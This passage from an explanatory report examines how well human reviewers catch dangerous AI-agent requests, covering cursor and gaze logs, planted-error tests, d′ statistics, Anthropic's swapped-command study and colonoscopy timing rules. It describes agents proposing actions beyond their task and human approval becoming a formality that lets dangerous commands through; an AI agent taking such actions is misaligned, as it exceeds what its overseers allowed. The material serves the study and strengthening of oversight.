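Window size also affects the record. A reviewer with a taller monitor might see 80 lines at once. At the same steady scrolling speed, line 180 would then be in view for 6 seconds instead of 4, but the reviewer would have twice as many lines on screen to look at. A long line may also run off the right-hand side, hiding the server's address. An analyst comparing reviewers needs each person's window size as well as the scroll position.

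### How closely the cursor follows the eyes

Cursor records might show which of the 40 visible lines the reviewer was reading. Huang, White and Dumais, in *No Clicks, No Problem*, reported that cursor position is closely related to gaze, especially on search results pages. Huang, White and Buscher (2012), in *User See, User Point*, then examined when the two agree by tracking the eyes and cursors of 36 people as each did 32 web searches.

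| What the cursor was doing | Share of the time | Median distance from the point of gaze |
|---|---|---|
| Staying still for at least a second | 58.8% | 6.2 cm |
| Moving around the page | 32.9% | 4.4 cm |
| Following a line of text | 2.5% | 4.0 cm |
| Moving towards a click | 5.7% | 2.0 cm |

The paper gives these distances in pixels, and the centimetres are calculated from the resolution of its monitors. The cursor was a good guide to gaze only in the last second before a click. For an approval, that second shows that the reviewer looked at the "Approve" button, which isn't in doubt. The cursor was still for most of the session, so a cursor far from line 180 doesn't suggest that the reviewer skipped the line.

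The cursor also trailed the eyes by about 0.7 seconds on average, with delays ranging from a quarter of a second to more than a second. Some people kept the cursor within about 3.5 cm of their gaze, and others averaged more than 7 cm. Neither age nor gender explained the difference, which the researchers attributed to personal habit. Differences in cursor distance between two reviewers would therefore mostly reflect how they use a mouse.

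The researchers improved on the raw cursor position with a model that also used the time since the page loaded, the time since the last movement and where the cursor went next. The model cut the overall error by 23.5%, but the typical vertical error fell only from 3.8 cm to 3.4 cm. If lines of code are half a centimetre apart, an error of 3.4 cm is about seven lines up or down. The cursor might therefore narrow the reviewer's likely focus from 40 lines to about 15, which isn't precise enough to show whether they were looking at line 180 or a line near it. People reading code may also use the mouse differently from people choosing a search result.

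Cursor records look much better in studies of choice. In *Through Their Eyes*, Huang, Guo and colleagues (2026) analysed 575 sessions in which people browsed a menu of 15 films and clicked on one. In more than 90% of sessions, the chosen film was among the two with the longest gaze and cursor times. But part of this agreement is automatic, because people have to move the cursor to a film to click on it. This doesn't happen in review, where a reviewer presses the same button whichever lines they have read.

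### Predicting the quality of work from behaviour logs

Interface records could still be useful without showing where anyone looked, if they distinguished careful work from careless work overall. Rzeszotarski and Kittur tested this in *Instrumenting the Crowd* (2011) on Amazon Mechanical Turk, an online marketplace for small paid tasks. Their method, task fingerprinting, logs clicks, key presses, scrolls, mouse movements, window changes and pauses. It merges a long run of scrolling into one event so that a worker can't look busy just by scrolling up and down. They then fit a statistical model to find which patterns go with good work.

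| Task | Submissions | How well the logs predicted quality |
|---|---|---|
| Tick the nouns in a list of 40 words | 185 | Sorted 78% correctly into pass or fail (calling everything a pass would get 63%) |
| Write keywords for four images | 114 | Sorted 93% correctly into honest or cheating (calling everything honest would get 85%) |
| Read a passage and answer questions | 63 | Correlation of 0.26 with the number of correct answers |

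The model for the nouns did better, at 83%, when it could also count the boxes a worker ticked. Rzeszotarski and Kittur removed that count because it is so close to the answer. The keyword model had a similar advantage because it relied partly on how many different characters people typed, and somebody who writes no keywords types very few. Approving a request provides no such evidence, because the reviewer presses the same button whether they have read everything or nothing.

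Of the three tasks, reading a passage is the most like reviewing a diff, and the logs predicted its scores least well. The correlation was 0.26, so the logs accounted for about 7% of the variation in scores. That might help a manager choose which of a thousand reviews to recheck, but it is far too weak to judge a single review.

Worker identity improved the model's predictions much more than behaviour did. For the nouns, the correlation between predicted and actual accuracy was 0.33 using behaviour alone and 0.89 after adding each worker's identity. Only 21 people produced the 185 submissions, so the model's training data probably included other work by most of the people whose accuracy it predicted. Its predictions could be less accurate for new workers.

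The logs also showed that the marketplace's figure for time spent on the noun task differed from the time people actually worked by an average of 21 seconds, on a task that took 73 seconds, because people could accept a task and leave it waiting.

Later researchers used such predictions to combine several people's answers. *Your Behavior Signals Your Reliability* (2018) presents models that use behaviour to estimate whether a judgement about a search result is correct and how accurate the worker is. When two reviewers disagree about a request, a team could similarly give more weight to the one whose records suggest more care. The team would first need reviews with known answers to check whether the records predict anything. Rzeszotarski and Kittur needed to grade only about a fifth of the submissions, 23 for the keywords and 37 for the nouns, before the predictions were better than chance.

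### Where programmers look when they search for defects

Eye-tracking studies of programmers help show which patterns to look for in a scroll log. One such pattern is an initial scan, in which a reviewer goes through all the code before returning to particular parts. *Developer Reading Behavior While Summarizing Java Methods* (2019) summarises two studies of it. In one, programmers who spent longer on a thorough first reading found the defect more efficiently. The other confirmed that scan time matters and found that experts concentrated more on the defects than novices did.

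The original experiment had only five reviewers and measured how quickly they found defects, not whether they found them. A scroll log could show a similar pattern as one complete pass through the diff followed by returns to certain lines. A reviewer who goes back to line 180 after reaching the end has probably found something there to think about.

Looking at less of the code is not a reliable sign of carelessness. *Correlates of Programmer Efficacy and Their Link to Experience* (2023) found that more effective programmers looked at fewer parts of the code and paused on them more briefly, much as expert radiologists examine less of an image. The correlations between efficacy and pause length were weak (−0.14 and −0.19), so an analyst couldn't identify a good programmer from pause length.

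Reviewers may also look longer at code because of what they have been told about it. Khojah, Gomes de Oliveira Neto and colleagues (2026), in *Same Scrutiny, More Time*, asked 32 software practitioners to review four Python files of about 77 lines each. Comments labelled some passages as AI-generated, although people had written all the code. The researchers rotated the labels so that some participants saw a passage with a label and others saw it without one.

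Participants' eyes rested longer on labelled passages, by up to 60% for more complex code. The researchers measured thoroughness by the average length of the jumps between fixations, which was similar with and without the label. Twenty of the 32 participants said the label had not changed their review criteria. The label also displayed the prompt that had supposedly produced the code, and 14 participants used the prompt in their reviews, so they may have spent some of the extra time comparing it with the code.

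Khojah and colleagues planted faults in the files but did not count how many of them participants found, so their results don't show whether the longer looks helped. They cite one study in which people who looked longer at faulty code found more bugs, and another in which total reviewing time was about the same for correct and incorrect code. If the second finding holds, the total time a reviewer spends on a diff is unlikely to reveal that it contains a fault, even if time on the faulty lines would.

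### Which signals separated people who caught silent defects

Dissanayake, Weerasinghe and colleagues (2026), in *Looks Fine to Me*, compared many of these signals with known outcomes. Their 36 participants, most of them intermediate Python programmers, each completed six short tasks with a coding agent. The agent produced each of the following twice:

- correct code
- code with a silent defect, which broke one of the task's requirements but passed the automatic checks
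- code with a visible failure, which failed the checks and came with a comment pointing out the problem

The researchers told participants that the checks covered only basic functions. They logged participants' messages to the agent, code edits, test runs, typing and cursor movements. Smart glasses recorded gaze, and a watch measured heart activity and breathing. After each task, participants rated their confidence in the result and how thoroughly they had checked the agent's work.

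Participants readily dealt with visible failures, partly because the experiment required them to pass the checks before moving on. They fixed only 28 of 71 silent defects (39%). Self-rated beginners fixed 17% and advanced programmers 57%. In 34 of the 43 tasks where a silent defect remained, participants rated their confidence at 4 or 5 out of 5.

| Signal in silent-defect tasks | Defect fixed | Defect not fixed |
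|---|---|---|
| Average time on the task | 10.8 minutes | 5.8 minutes |
| Share of the time without typing | 62% | 43% |
| Self-rated thoroughness (out of 5) | 4.14 | 3.49 |
| Confidence, first round (out of 5) | 4.30 | 4.12 |
| Confidence, second round (out of 5) | 4.22 | 3.94 |
| Fixations per minute | 147 | 167 |

The two groups differed most clearly in time spent, but this difference overstates how much extra time would help. Participants who found a defect still had to correct it and test the fix, so they spent some of the extra five minutes after finding it. Time was also a poor predictor of success across tasks. Participants spent an average of 8.7 minutes on a task about overlapping class times, where only 1 of 12 fixed the defect, and 6.1 minutes on a billing task, where 9 of 12 did.

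The successful participants may have paused their typing to read and think, or to wait while the agent made a correction. If they were reading, a short idle cutoff would have removed some of the time that distinguished them from the other participants. Typing speed, cursor speed and the distance the cursor travelled did not distinguish the groups.

The gaze figures look less useful when each person's results are compared across tasks. The sixteen participants who fixed one silent defect and missed the other made about seven more fixations a minute on the task where they succeeded, the opposite of the overall pattern. These were general measures of eye movement, so they don't show whether looking at the faulty line would have been a better signal. The heart and breathing measures did not separate the groups either.

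Self-rated thoroughness was informative only relative to a participant's usual rating. The same 16 people rated themselves 0.93 points higher on average on the task where they fixed the defect. They gave the rating afterwards, so finding a defect may have made them feel thorough.

The kind of check participants ran mattered more than whether they ran one. In the billing task, the agent's code ignored refunds instead of subtracting them from the customer's total. Generic checks, such as rerunning the supplied example or asking the agent to "check" the code, would not necessarily reveal this fault. A test with a cancelled charge was relevant to the requirements but would still miss the fault. A test with a charge followed by an equal refund would expose it, because the total should then be zero.

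| How far participants got | Silent-defect tasks, out of 71 |
|---|---|
| Did something beyond the required check | 65 |
| Checked something relevant to the requirements | 40 |
| Produced evidence that could reveal the defect | 35 |
| Recognised the defect | 30 |
| Fixed it | 26 |

Participants fixed 28 defects in total, two of them without a relevant check. An analyst who counted any extra check as a sign of scrutiny would have accepted 65 of the 71 reviews, although participants fixed fewer than half of the defects in them. Relevant checks were a better sign, since 26 of the 40 tasks with one ended in a fix. In five cases, a participant produced evidence that revealed the defect but did not see what it meant.

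An event log doesn't show whether a check was relevant or generic. The researchers read and classified participants' messages and test inputs. A second person independently classified about a quarter of them and agreed with the first classifier 75% of the time. A live reviewer's manager doesn't know where the defect is, but could still compare each test's inputs with the list of requirements to see which requirements nobody tested.

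In the second round, after participants had seen how their first three solutions performed, they fixed 51% of silent defects, up from 28%. The share of tasks with at least one extra check stayed at about 92%. A count of checks would therefore not have shown the improvement, which came from participants noticing more of the defects. Practice with the tasks may explain some of the improvement.

Scrutiny may also depend on what the reviewer has just seen. Participants fixed 12 of 24 silent defects that came immediately after a visible failure, but only 1 of 11 when a correct task came in between. The second figure comes from six people, and Dissanayake and colleagues treat the difference as suggestive. If the difference is real, records from the minutes after an obvious failure will overstate how carefully a reviewer usually works.

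## Testing time signals against planted errors

Dissanayake and colleagues planted the defects themselves, so they could tell which signals went with catching one. An organisation can test its own approvals the same way, by planting requests that look bad but can do no harm, recording how reviewers respond, and checking whether decision time or another signal separates the errors they catch from those they miss. Until it does this, a threshold such as three seconds is only a guess about its reviewers and requests.

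*Agent Reliability Profiles in Financial Services* (2026) recommends such tests, which it calls habituation testing, as part of a proposal for documenting what a bank's AI agents may do and how well its controls work. According to the proposal, an agent is in practice more autonomous than its settings suggest if human approval is a formality. It also lists approval times and rejection rates as evidence.

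### How to run the test

A test of decision times has four steps:

1. Write bad requests of the kinds reviewers really see. For each one, write a harmless counterpart that differs only in the detail that makes the first one bad.
2. Insert both among real requests at random moments, and intercept them so that nothing runs whichever button the reviewer presses.
3. Record the decision, along with the signals the organisation already stores for ordinary approvals.
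4. Sort the decisions into time bands, and calculate the catch rate and the false-alarm rate in each band.

Suppose that a company gives each of its 40 reviewers 10 bad requests and 10 harmless counterparts, with these invented results:

| Decision time | Bad requests rejected | Harmless requests rejected | Sensitivity (*d′*) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Under 3 s | 12 of 120 (10%) | 4 of 180 (2%) | 0.7 |
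| 3 to 10 s | 52 of 130 (40%) | 7 of 130 (5%) | 1.4 |
| 10 to 30 s | 65 of 100 (65%) | 5 of 65 (8%) | 1.8 |
| Over 30 s | 30 of 50 (60%) | 3 of 25 (12%) | 1.4 |

Decisions made in under three seconds were much worse than the rest. Decisions that took more than 30 seconds were no better than those that took 10 to 30, so a manager would have no reason to prefer them.

The last column combines the two rates into one measure of how well reviewers tell bad requests from harmless ones:

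*d′* = Z(catch rate) − Z(false-alarm rate)

Z converts a percentage into a distance from the middle of the bell curve, in standard deviations, so Z(50%) is 0 and Z(84%) is about 1. A reviewer who rejects bad and harmless requests equally often has a *d′* of 0, and one with a catch rate of 84% and a false-alarm rate of 16% has a *d′* of about 2. Rejecting more requests of both kinds raises the catch rate but leaves *d′* about the same.

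*Same Performance, Hidden Bias* (Benk and Miller, 2026) shows why the analyst needs both rates. In its experiment, 290 people judged whether a set of 16 words contained a particular theme, with different kinds of help from an AI system. People who explored the evidence without a recommendation took an average of 48.5 seconds, and people who received only a recommendation took 28.9. Neither overall accuracy nor *d′* differed significantly between the groups. The recommendations did make people readier to say that the theme was present, so the two groups tended to make different mistakes. The slower group applied a stricter standard of evidence but was not significantly better at telling whether the theme was present.

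Every caught error is a rejection and every missed one is an approval, so anything that slows rejections will make slow decisions look more effective when results are grouped into time bands. Ending the measurement at the click, before the reviewer types a reason, removes part of the problem. A better method is to leave out the time spent on the planted request and use the reviewer's median time on, say, the ten ordinary approvals just before it. If reviewers who have been approving requests in a second or two miss more of the planted errors, the signal works in the form the company would use, because live logs are almost entirely ordinary approvals.

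### Choosing the planted errors

Catch rates depend heavily on which errors the organisation plants. In *EduPanel* (2026), experts checked an AI system's ratings of teaching videos, including some ratings with planted errors. They caught 29% of the errors when the rating was off by two points, 41% when it was off by three and 55% when it was off by four, with a false-alarm rate of 10%. Participants who had to approve every action in Yan's simulated day stopped most of the public posts but few of the calls to the airport, so testing them on only one of these items would have given a misleading picture of their scrutiny.

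Each planted request should go to many reviewers, in random order, so that nobody receives mostly easy ones. The mix should also resemble the dangers the organisation worries about. A high catch rate for commands that obviously delete files does not show that reviewers would notice customer data leaving the company.

The experts in *EduPanel* also noticed more than they acted on. They revised 21% of their own ratings when the AI system was wrong, only slightly more than the 17% they revised when it was right. Asking reviewers afterwards whether a request looked suspicious could therefore produce a much better result than counting how many requests they rejected.

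Airports have more experience with planted errors than most organisations. Many use threat image projection, which adds stored X-ray images of guns, knives and bombs to the images of passengers' bags. Under EU rules, screeners who catch too few of these must retrain and pass a test before they return to screening. Riz à Porta, Sterchi and Schwaninger (2022), in *How Realistic Is Threat Image Projection for X-ray Baggage Screening?*, asked 51 screeners at a European airport to rate the realism of 600 altered images. After a correction for the mix of images, 34% looked unrealistic. In some, the weapon seemed to pass through another object, and in others it lay in an implausible place, such as on top of a small purse. The share that looked unrealistic was 65% for weapons added to loose items in a tray and 8% for weapons added to a bag.

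Screeners at that airport caught 88% of the planted threats. Riz à Porta and colleagues think this probably overstates the share of real threats they would catch, because unrealistic images should be easier to spot. The scores are still useful for comparing screeners, since those who do better on planted threats also do better on a separate certification test.

Reviewers can recognize a planted approval request by a server name that nobody at the company uses, or a command unrelated to the agent's task. One way to check for this is to ask a colleague to pick the harmless counterparts out of a batch of real requests. If the colleague can, something other than danger marks them as planted, and the bad versions probably have the same flaw.

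### Differences between reviewers

Two invented reviewers, Farah and Goran, each receive 40 planted errors. Farah usually decides quickly and Goran usually takes his time.

| | Decisions under 3 s | Decisions of 3 s or more |
|---|---|---|
| Farah | Caught 6 of 30 (20%) | Caught 2 of 10 (20%) |
| Goran | Caught 7 of 10 (70%) | Caught 21 of 30 (70%) |
| Both together | Caught 13 of 40 (33%) | Caught 23 of 40 (58%) |

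Neither reviewer caught more when deciding slowly. Slower decisions look much better in the combined figures because decision time is a sign of who was reviewing. It could help the company decide whom to train, but these results give no reason to think that Farah would catch more if she slowed down.

Real data may have the same problem. *Interrupting the Chain* (2026) reports a study in which people judged whether texts came from an AI system. They were right 47.8% of the time when they took 34 seconds (the median) or less, and 56.4% of the time when they took longer. The researchers present the difference as exploratory because each person gave several answers and the analysis did not separate differences between people from differences between decisions.

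People can differ a lot in speed. *Can AI Explanations Make You Change Your Mind?* (2025) measured how long participants took to make a second decision after seeing an AI system's suggestion. Differences between participants accounted for about a quarter of the unexplained variation in the logarithm of the times, and differences between tasks for about 1%. Participants took about half as long when the suggestion agreed with their first choice, so a quick approval may mean that the agent proposed what the reviewer already had in mind.

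The remedy is to compare each reviewer's fast decisions with their own slow ones. With many reviewers, an analyst can do this in a single statistical model that gives each reviewer a separate baseline catch rate. Giving each planted request its own baseline also helps, since some are harder to catch than others.

### How many planted errors are enough

A small test can detect only large differences. To have an 80% chance of detecting a real difference between two time bands, at the usual 5% significance level, the company needs the following numbers if the decisions are independent:

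| Catch rates in the two bands | Planted errors needed in each band |
|---|---|
| 10% and 40% | About 30 |
| 40% and 50% | About 385 |

One reviewer's decisions are correlated, because a careful reviewer tends to be careful each time. If a fifth of the variation in results comes from differences between reviewers, testing 40 people on ten planted errors each (400 in total) estimates the overall catch rate only as precisely as about 143 independent decisions would. Recruiting more reviewers adds more information than giving the same reviewers more errors.

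Ten planted errors are too few to grade individual reviewers. A reviewer who catches 4 of them could plausibly have a true catch rate from 17% to 69%.

Planted errors are rare, so results come in slowly. If each of the 40 reviewers handles 50 requests a day and one in 200 is a planted error, the company needs 40 working days to collect 400 results. It could plant more, but that would change how reviewers behave.

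### When the test changes the reviewer

Planted errors make bad requests more common, which may weaken the prevalence effect. If one real request in 1,000 is bad and the company adds one planted error for every 200 real requests, reviewers meet about six times as many bad requests as before. They may then take longer over each request and catch a larger share of the bad ones.

Becker, Rodriguez and colleagues (2026) measured this effect in the laboratory in *Reducing the low-prevalence effect with probe trials*. In their first experiment, 102 students looked for a letter T among Ls, and 10% of the ordinary displays contained a T. The researchers then added 50 displays in which a T was more common and told students after each one whether they had been right. With these added displays, students found more of the Ts in the ordinary displays and took longer to decide correctly that a display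 had no T (2.99 seconds instead of 2.76).

When students had to look for both Ts and Os, they improved most on whichever letter the researchers had planted more often. A company that plants mostly file deletions may therefore make its reviewers better at noticing deletions but little better at noticing data transfers. Its measured catch rate would then be higher than the rate before the test began and higher than the rate for dangers it had not planted. The first planted error that each reviewer meets is the best guide to ordinary behaviour, because they have not yet learned anything from the test.

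Reviewers who know that tests occur may also be more careful for a while. Becker and colleagues cite an experiment in which filming people improved their detection overall, although they still missed a larger share of rare targets than of common ones. Secret tests avoid this, but reviewers who find out may feel tricked. As a compromise, the company could announce that tests will happen without saying when, then compare the first weeks with later ones. It should also watch the false-alarm rate, since reviewers may begin to reject anything unusual because they assume it is a test.

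### Why a fast approval may still have been read

Even a signal that passes the test can be wrong about most of the approvals it flags. Suppose that 90% of unread approvals and 15% of read ones take less than three seconds. The table shows what happens in two teams that each make 1,000 approvals:

| | Team that leaves 60% unread | Team that leaves 10% unread |
|---|---|---|
| Unread approvals under 3 s | 540 of 600 | 90 of 100 |
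| Read approvals under 3 s | 60 of 400 | 135 of 900 |
| All approvals under 3 s | 600 | 225 |
| Chance that a fast approval was unread | 540 / 600 = 90% | 90 / 225 = 40% |

The signal is equally good in both teams. An unread approval is six times as likely to be fast as a read one (90% against 15%), so learning that an approval was fast multiplies by six the odds that it was unread. In the first team the odds rise from 3 to 2 to 9 to 1. In the second they rise from 1 to 9 to 6 to 9, still less than even. A manager who accused the second team's reviewers of not reading their 225 fast approvals would be wrong about 135 of them.

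The same figures support a much firmer judgement about the team. If *F* is the share of approvals that were fast, the share that nobody read is:

unread share = (*F* − 0.15) / 0.75

The first team has 60% fast approvals, which gives an estimated unread share of 60%. The second has 22.5%, which gives 10%. With 1,000 approvals, chance variation moves the second estimate by about 3.5 percentage points either way, so the manager can say with some confidence that about 100 of the second team's approvals were unread, without knowing which ones.

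The estimate is accurate only if the 90% and 15% are. If a team handles many familiar commands, its members might properly read and approve 30% of their requests in under three seconds. The formula would give an unread share of 20% even if the team had read every request. An organisation needs separate figures for each type of request, and should be wary of using one team's figures for another.

Planted errors show only indirectly whether a reviewer read the material, because a reviewer who misses one may have read it and misjudged it. Occasionally asking a question straight after an approval, such as which server the data was going to, would help to distinguish misjudging from not reading. If the reviewer can't answer, they either didn't read that part or didn't take it in.

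### Anthropic's test with 1,053 people

The largest published test of planted errors in agent approvals appears to be one Anthropic reported in August 2026. A research vendor recruited 1,053 paid professional testers for what they understood to be a coding study. They knew they were being evaluated, but not on which behaviour. Partway through each session, one permission prompt showed a clearly dangerous command in place of the real one. Only the displayed text changed, so approving the prompt did not run the dangerous command. Anthropic also tested auto mode, its automated check, on the same commands.

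| | Tester rejected | Tester approved | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Auto mode blocked | 137 | 800 | 937 |
| Auto mode allowed | 6 | 110 | 116 |
| Total | 143 | 910 | 1,053 |

The testers caught 13.6% of the dangerous commands and auto mode caught 89%. Each tester saw only one dangerous command, so the results are independent and the testers' margin of error is about two percentage points. About one dangerous command in ten got past both the tester and auto mode.

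Testers blocked about 17% of the dangerous commands early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more prompts. Fatigue, habit or a reasonable expectation of another harmless prompt could explain the drop. Anthropic doesn't explain how it chose when to make each swap. If the timing wasn't random, the testers who saw a dangerous command late may have differed from those who saw one early, for example by clicking through prompts faster.

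The result is strong evidence that people can approve an obviously dangerous command, but the 13.6% catch rate may not apply to daily work. The testers worked in an environment built for the study instead of on their own projects, so they had less to lose and may have been less careful. They also knew they were being evaluated, which may have made them more careful. The catch rate was far below the 45% for the conventional prompt in the experiment by Hossain and colleagues, but a single dangerous command in a long session is closer to what developers face than that experiment's even mix of safe and unsafe requests.

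Anthropic sells Claude Code, which includes auto mode, and used the study to justify making auto mode the default. Its published comparison covers only dangerous commands. Without false-alarm rates from the same sessions, nobody can calculate how well the testers or auto mode separated dangerous commands from safe ones. A rough guess is possible for the testers, because in everyday use people approve about 97% of permission prompts and reject about 3%. If the testers rejected harmless prompts at that 3% rate, their *d′* would be about 0.8, close to that of the fastest reviewers in the invented test above.

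Anthropic published no decision times, so the study can't show whether the 910 testers who approved the command decided faster than the 143 who refused it.

### Time and protection in three permission designs

Yan's study, also from August 2026, did record time. Each of its 113 participants decided on every action, set standing rules in advance, or saw only the 10 actions that a model had not cleared. Those 10 included all 7 actions that went beyond the task.

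| Design | Participants | Average prompts | Average total time | Excess actions blocked |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Approve every action | 34 | 18.0 | 142.1 s | 59.6% |
| Model clears some actions | 44 | 10.0 | 120.0 s | 53.9% |
| Standing rules | 35 | 10.9 | 128.8 s, with rule setup | 39.6% |

The group that spent the most time also blocked the most, but participants with standing rules spent longer than those helped by the model and blocked less. Time per prompt was no better a guide. Participants helped by the model spent 12.0 seconds per prompt, compared with 7.9 seconds for those asked about every request, but blocked slightly less. The model had already removed many of the easy requests, which would raise the average even if nobody thought any harder.

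After adjustment, participants with standing rules blocked 20.1 percentage points fewer excess actions than those who approved everything (uncertainty range 8.1 to 32.1). Their total times differed by 12.9 seconds, with a range that includes zero. The two designs therefore took about the same time but gave clearly different protection. "Never" rules stopped 31 of the 97 excess actions that the standing-rules group blocked, without taking any time at the prompt. Yan added participants to this group after random assignment had ended, but the original random sample gave a similar result.

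Yan compared total times between designs, not the times of right and wrong decisions, and neither Hossain and colleagues nor Dissanayake and colleagues published times for individual approvals. No published study appears to have linked the time a person took over an individual agent action to whether they caught a bad one. A test like Anthropic's could do this if it also recorded when each prompt appeared and when the tester answered.

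## Minimum review times and delayed confirmation buttons

If reviewers miss most planted errors when they decide in under three seconds, an organisation may want to prevent decisions that fast. It can set a minimum review time for each item, or for a reviewer's average, and check the records for compliance. It can also use a delayed confirmation button, which stays disabled until a countdown ends.

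### Stray clicks and time to think

Some delays exist only to prevent unintended clicks. When a website tries to install an add-on in Firefox, the confirmation button is disabled at first. Without the delay, a hostile page could ask a visitor to double-click a certain spot and open the install dialog between the two clicks, so that the second click confirmed the installation.

A delay of about a second is usually enough to stop a click that was already in motion when the prompt appeared. On Chrome's certificate warnings, a one-second delay would have blocked the 2% or so of clicks that came almost at once and barely affected the rest. The countdown should run only while the prompt is visible and in front. Otherwise, a page could keep the prompt hidden until the button became active.

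A delay meant to make people think has to be much longer, and the right length depends on the item. During a five-second countdown, an average reader gets through a third of a 60-word request, but needs far less time than that to read `python3 setup.py`.

### The six-minute standard in colonoscopy

Colonoscopy has a well-studied minimum review time. A doctor passes a camera on a flexible tube to the far end of the large bowel, then looks for growths while withdrawing it, which takes several minutes. The main targets are adenomas, which can turn into cancer. Figures for withdrawal time usually cover only examinations where the doctor removed nothing.

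Barclay, Vicari and colleagues (2006), in *Colonoscopic withdrawal times and adenoma detection during screening colonoscopy*, compared 12 experienced doctors in one practice who performed first-time screenings on 2,053 people. The doctors' average withdrawal times ranged from 3.1 to 16.8 minutes. Those who averaged at least six minutes, which experts already considered the minimum for an adequate inspection, found growths in 28.3% of patients, compared with 11.8% for those who averaged less.

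Sawhney, Cury and colleagues (2008), in *Effect of institution-wide policy of colonoscopy withdrawal time*, studied a hospital that asked all 42 of its endoscopists, the doctors who perform colonoscopies, to spend at least seven minutes withdrawing the scope. Over 23,910 colonoscopies, the share that met the target rose from 65% to almost 100%. The number of polyps found per colonoscopy was 0.48 at the start and did not increase, either overall or for any size of polyp.

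The policy could slow only about a third of the examinations, since the rest already met the target. If the extra time had raised the number of polyps found in that third by a quarter, the overall figure would still have risen from 0.48 to about 0.52. An increase of that size should have been visible across so many procedures, though a much smaller one might not have been.

### How a correlation between people can fail as a rule

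The question behind the policy study, as the journal digest NEJM Clinician put it, is whether longer withdrawals improve detection or are only a sign of a more thorough doctor. The search model from industrial inspection can illustrate the second possibility. Suppose a thorough doctor looks behind the folds of the bowel wall and could eventually find 90% of growths (*p* = 0.9), with a mean search time of 3 minutes. A less thorough doctor looks only at the surfaces that face the camera, so could never find more than half (*p* = 0.5), but has a mean search time of 2 minutes.

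| | Withdrawal time | Growths found |
|---|---|---|
| Thorough doctor | 8 minutes | 84% |
| Less thorough doctor | 5 minutes | 46% |
| Less thorough doctor under a seven-minute rule | 7 minutes | 48% |
| Less thorough doctor, taught to look behind folds | 5 minutes | 73% |
| Less thorough doctor, taught to look behind folds | 8 minutes | 84% |

The doctor who takes longer finds far more, but a seven-minute minimum closes almost none of the gap, because the less thorough doctor spends the extra time on surfaces already searched. Teaching that doctor better search technique closes most of the gap without extra time. After that training, three more minutes raise the detection rate by another 11 percentage points.

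Results from Barclay's group fit this account. In *Effect of a time-dependent colonoscopic withdrawal protocol on adenoma detection* (2008), the same practice combined a minimum withdrawal time of eight minutes with training in how to inspect the bowel. According to NEJM Clinician, doctors aimed to spend two minutes on each segment of the colon. They also had to examine the hidden sides of folds, inflate the bowel properly and suck out leftover liquid. The share of patients in whom they found a growth rose from 23.5% in the first study to 34.7%.

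Hsieh, Tseng and Chou (2009), in *Targeting Withdrawal Time to 6 Minutes can Increase Polyp Detection During Colonoscopy*, used the same contrast to explain why the hospital policy had failed, arguing that it changed the time but not the technique. Their own evidence comes only from Hsieh, who aimed for six minutes and spent the additional time looking behind folds, cleaning and inflating. His average rose from 4.2 to 5.7 minutes, and the share of patients in whom he found an adenoma rose from 23.7% to 33.9%. Nearly all the extra adenomas were smaller than half a centimetre. This is weak evidence for a rule that others have to follow, because it compares one year with the next for a single doctor who wanted to improve.

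However, technique can't fully explain Barclay's improvement. In the 2008 study, doctors who still averaged less than eight minutes found growths in 23.3% of patients, almost exactly the rate before the protocol, although they had received the same instruction. Those who averaged eight minutes or more found them in 37.8%. Either the technique takes time to apply, or the doctors who ignored the minimum time also ignored the instruction.

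### What randomised trials of longer withdrawals found

Later researchers assigned withdrawal times at random, so differences between doctors can't explain the results. In *Impact of 9-Minute Withdrawal Time on the Adenoma Detection Rate* (2022), 1,027 patients had a nine-minute or six-minute withdrawal, and doctors used a timer to adjust their speed. Doctors found at least one adenoma in 36.6% of the nine-minute group and 27.1% of the six-minute group. The gain was larger for less experienced doctors (36.8% against 23.5%).

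The Hospitalist describes a second trial by the same Chinese group, in which 15 doctors examined 733 people twice each in one session, once at the nine-minute pace and once at the six-minute pace, in random order. The first look missed 14.5% of adenomas at the nine-minute pace and 36.6% at the six-minute pace. This design exaggerates the difference, because the slower second look after a six-minute one was also better at finding what the first had missed. A fairer measure is the share of people with at least one adenoma found, which was 42.3% for nine minutes and 33.5% for six. Aziz, Haghbin and colleagues (2023), in *9-Minute Withdrawal Time Improves Adenoma Detection Rate Compared With 6-Minute Withdrawal Time*, combined three randomised trials with 2,159 patients and estimated a 23% relative increase in detection, with an uncertainty range of 9% to 40%.

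Extra time can therefore help even when nobody teaches a new technique, so the failure of the seven-minute policy is harder to explain. One likely reason is that a timer that sets the pace throughout the examination spreads the extra minutes over the whole bowel, whereas a doctor can meet a required total by lingering anywhere. The trials also added three minutes, while the policy may have added only one or two to many examinations. Doctors in a trial may also search more carefully because they know that researchers are counting what they find. The trials are better evidence that time can improve detection, while the policy study is better evidence of what happens when a hospital only issues a rule.

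Comparisons between doctors can also make extra time look less useful than it is. Khader, Artoul and colleagues (2026), in *Association Between Colonoscopy Withdrawal Time and Adenoma Detection*, analysed 31,780 colonoscopies from 2025. They gave each of 107 endoscopists an average inspection time, based only on examinations with no growth and no tissue sample, and compared detection across all of that doctor's patients:

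| Doctor's average inspection time | Patients with an adenoma found |
|---|---|
| 3.6 minutes | 14.2% |
| 5.6 minutes | 20.9% |
| 6.9 minutes | 23.0% |
| 8.6 minutes | 22.1% |

In the trials, going from six minutes to nine raised detection by about nine percentage points, although the figures above suggest little gain from slowing down beyond seven. Some doctors may be slow because they need more time. *Human-machine collaboration in colorectal cancer screening*, a review of AI assistance, reports that strong endoscopists detect many adenomas in a short time, while weaker ones need 11 to 14 minutes. The slowest group may therefore include both the most careful doctors and the least skilled.

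Khader and colleagues also show that raw times can be very misleading. Doctors found adenomas in 9.3% of examinations that took under six minutes and 37.6% of those that took more than ten, but the longer times included time spent removing what they found.

In 2024, two American specialist societies raised their recommended minimum from six minutes to eight. The minimum applies to a doctor's average over normal examinations, so a doctor can still finish an easy one quickly. Only 20 of the 107 endoscopists met the eight-minute minimum in 2025. Ziad Gellad, a gastroenterologist at Duke University who was not involved in the Chinese trials, told The Hospitalist that measuring the time is helpful when a doctor's detection or miss rates fall short of the goal, but that "timing the withdrawal should not be a goal in and of itself".

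### Directing attention without adding time

Time may matter partly because it lets doctors look in more places, so telling them where to look might achieve the same result faster. The American Gastroenterological Association's article *Peripheral gaze guidance improves adenoma detection rate* describes a Japanese trial that tested this on 400 patients. An eye tracker on the monitor played a high tone when the doctor looked at the edges of the picture and a low warning tone when they did not. Doctors in the comparison group heard an uninformative continuous tone.

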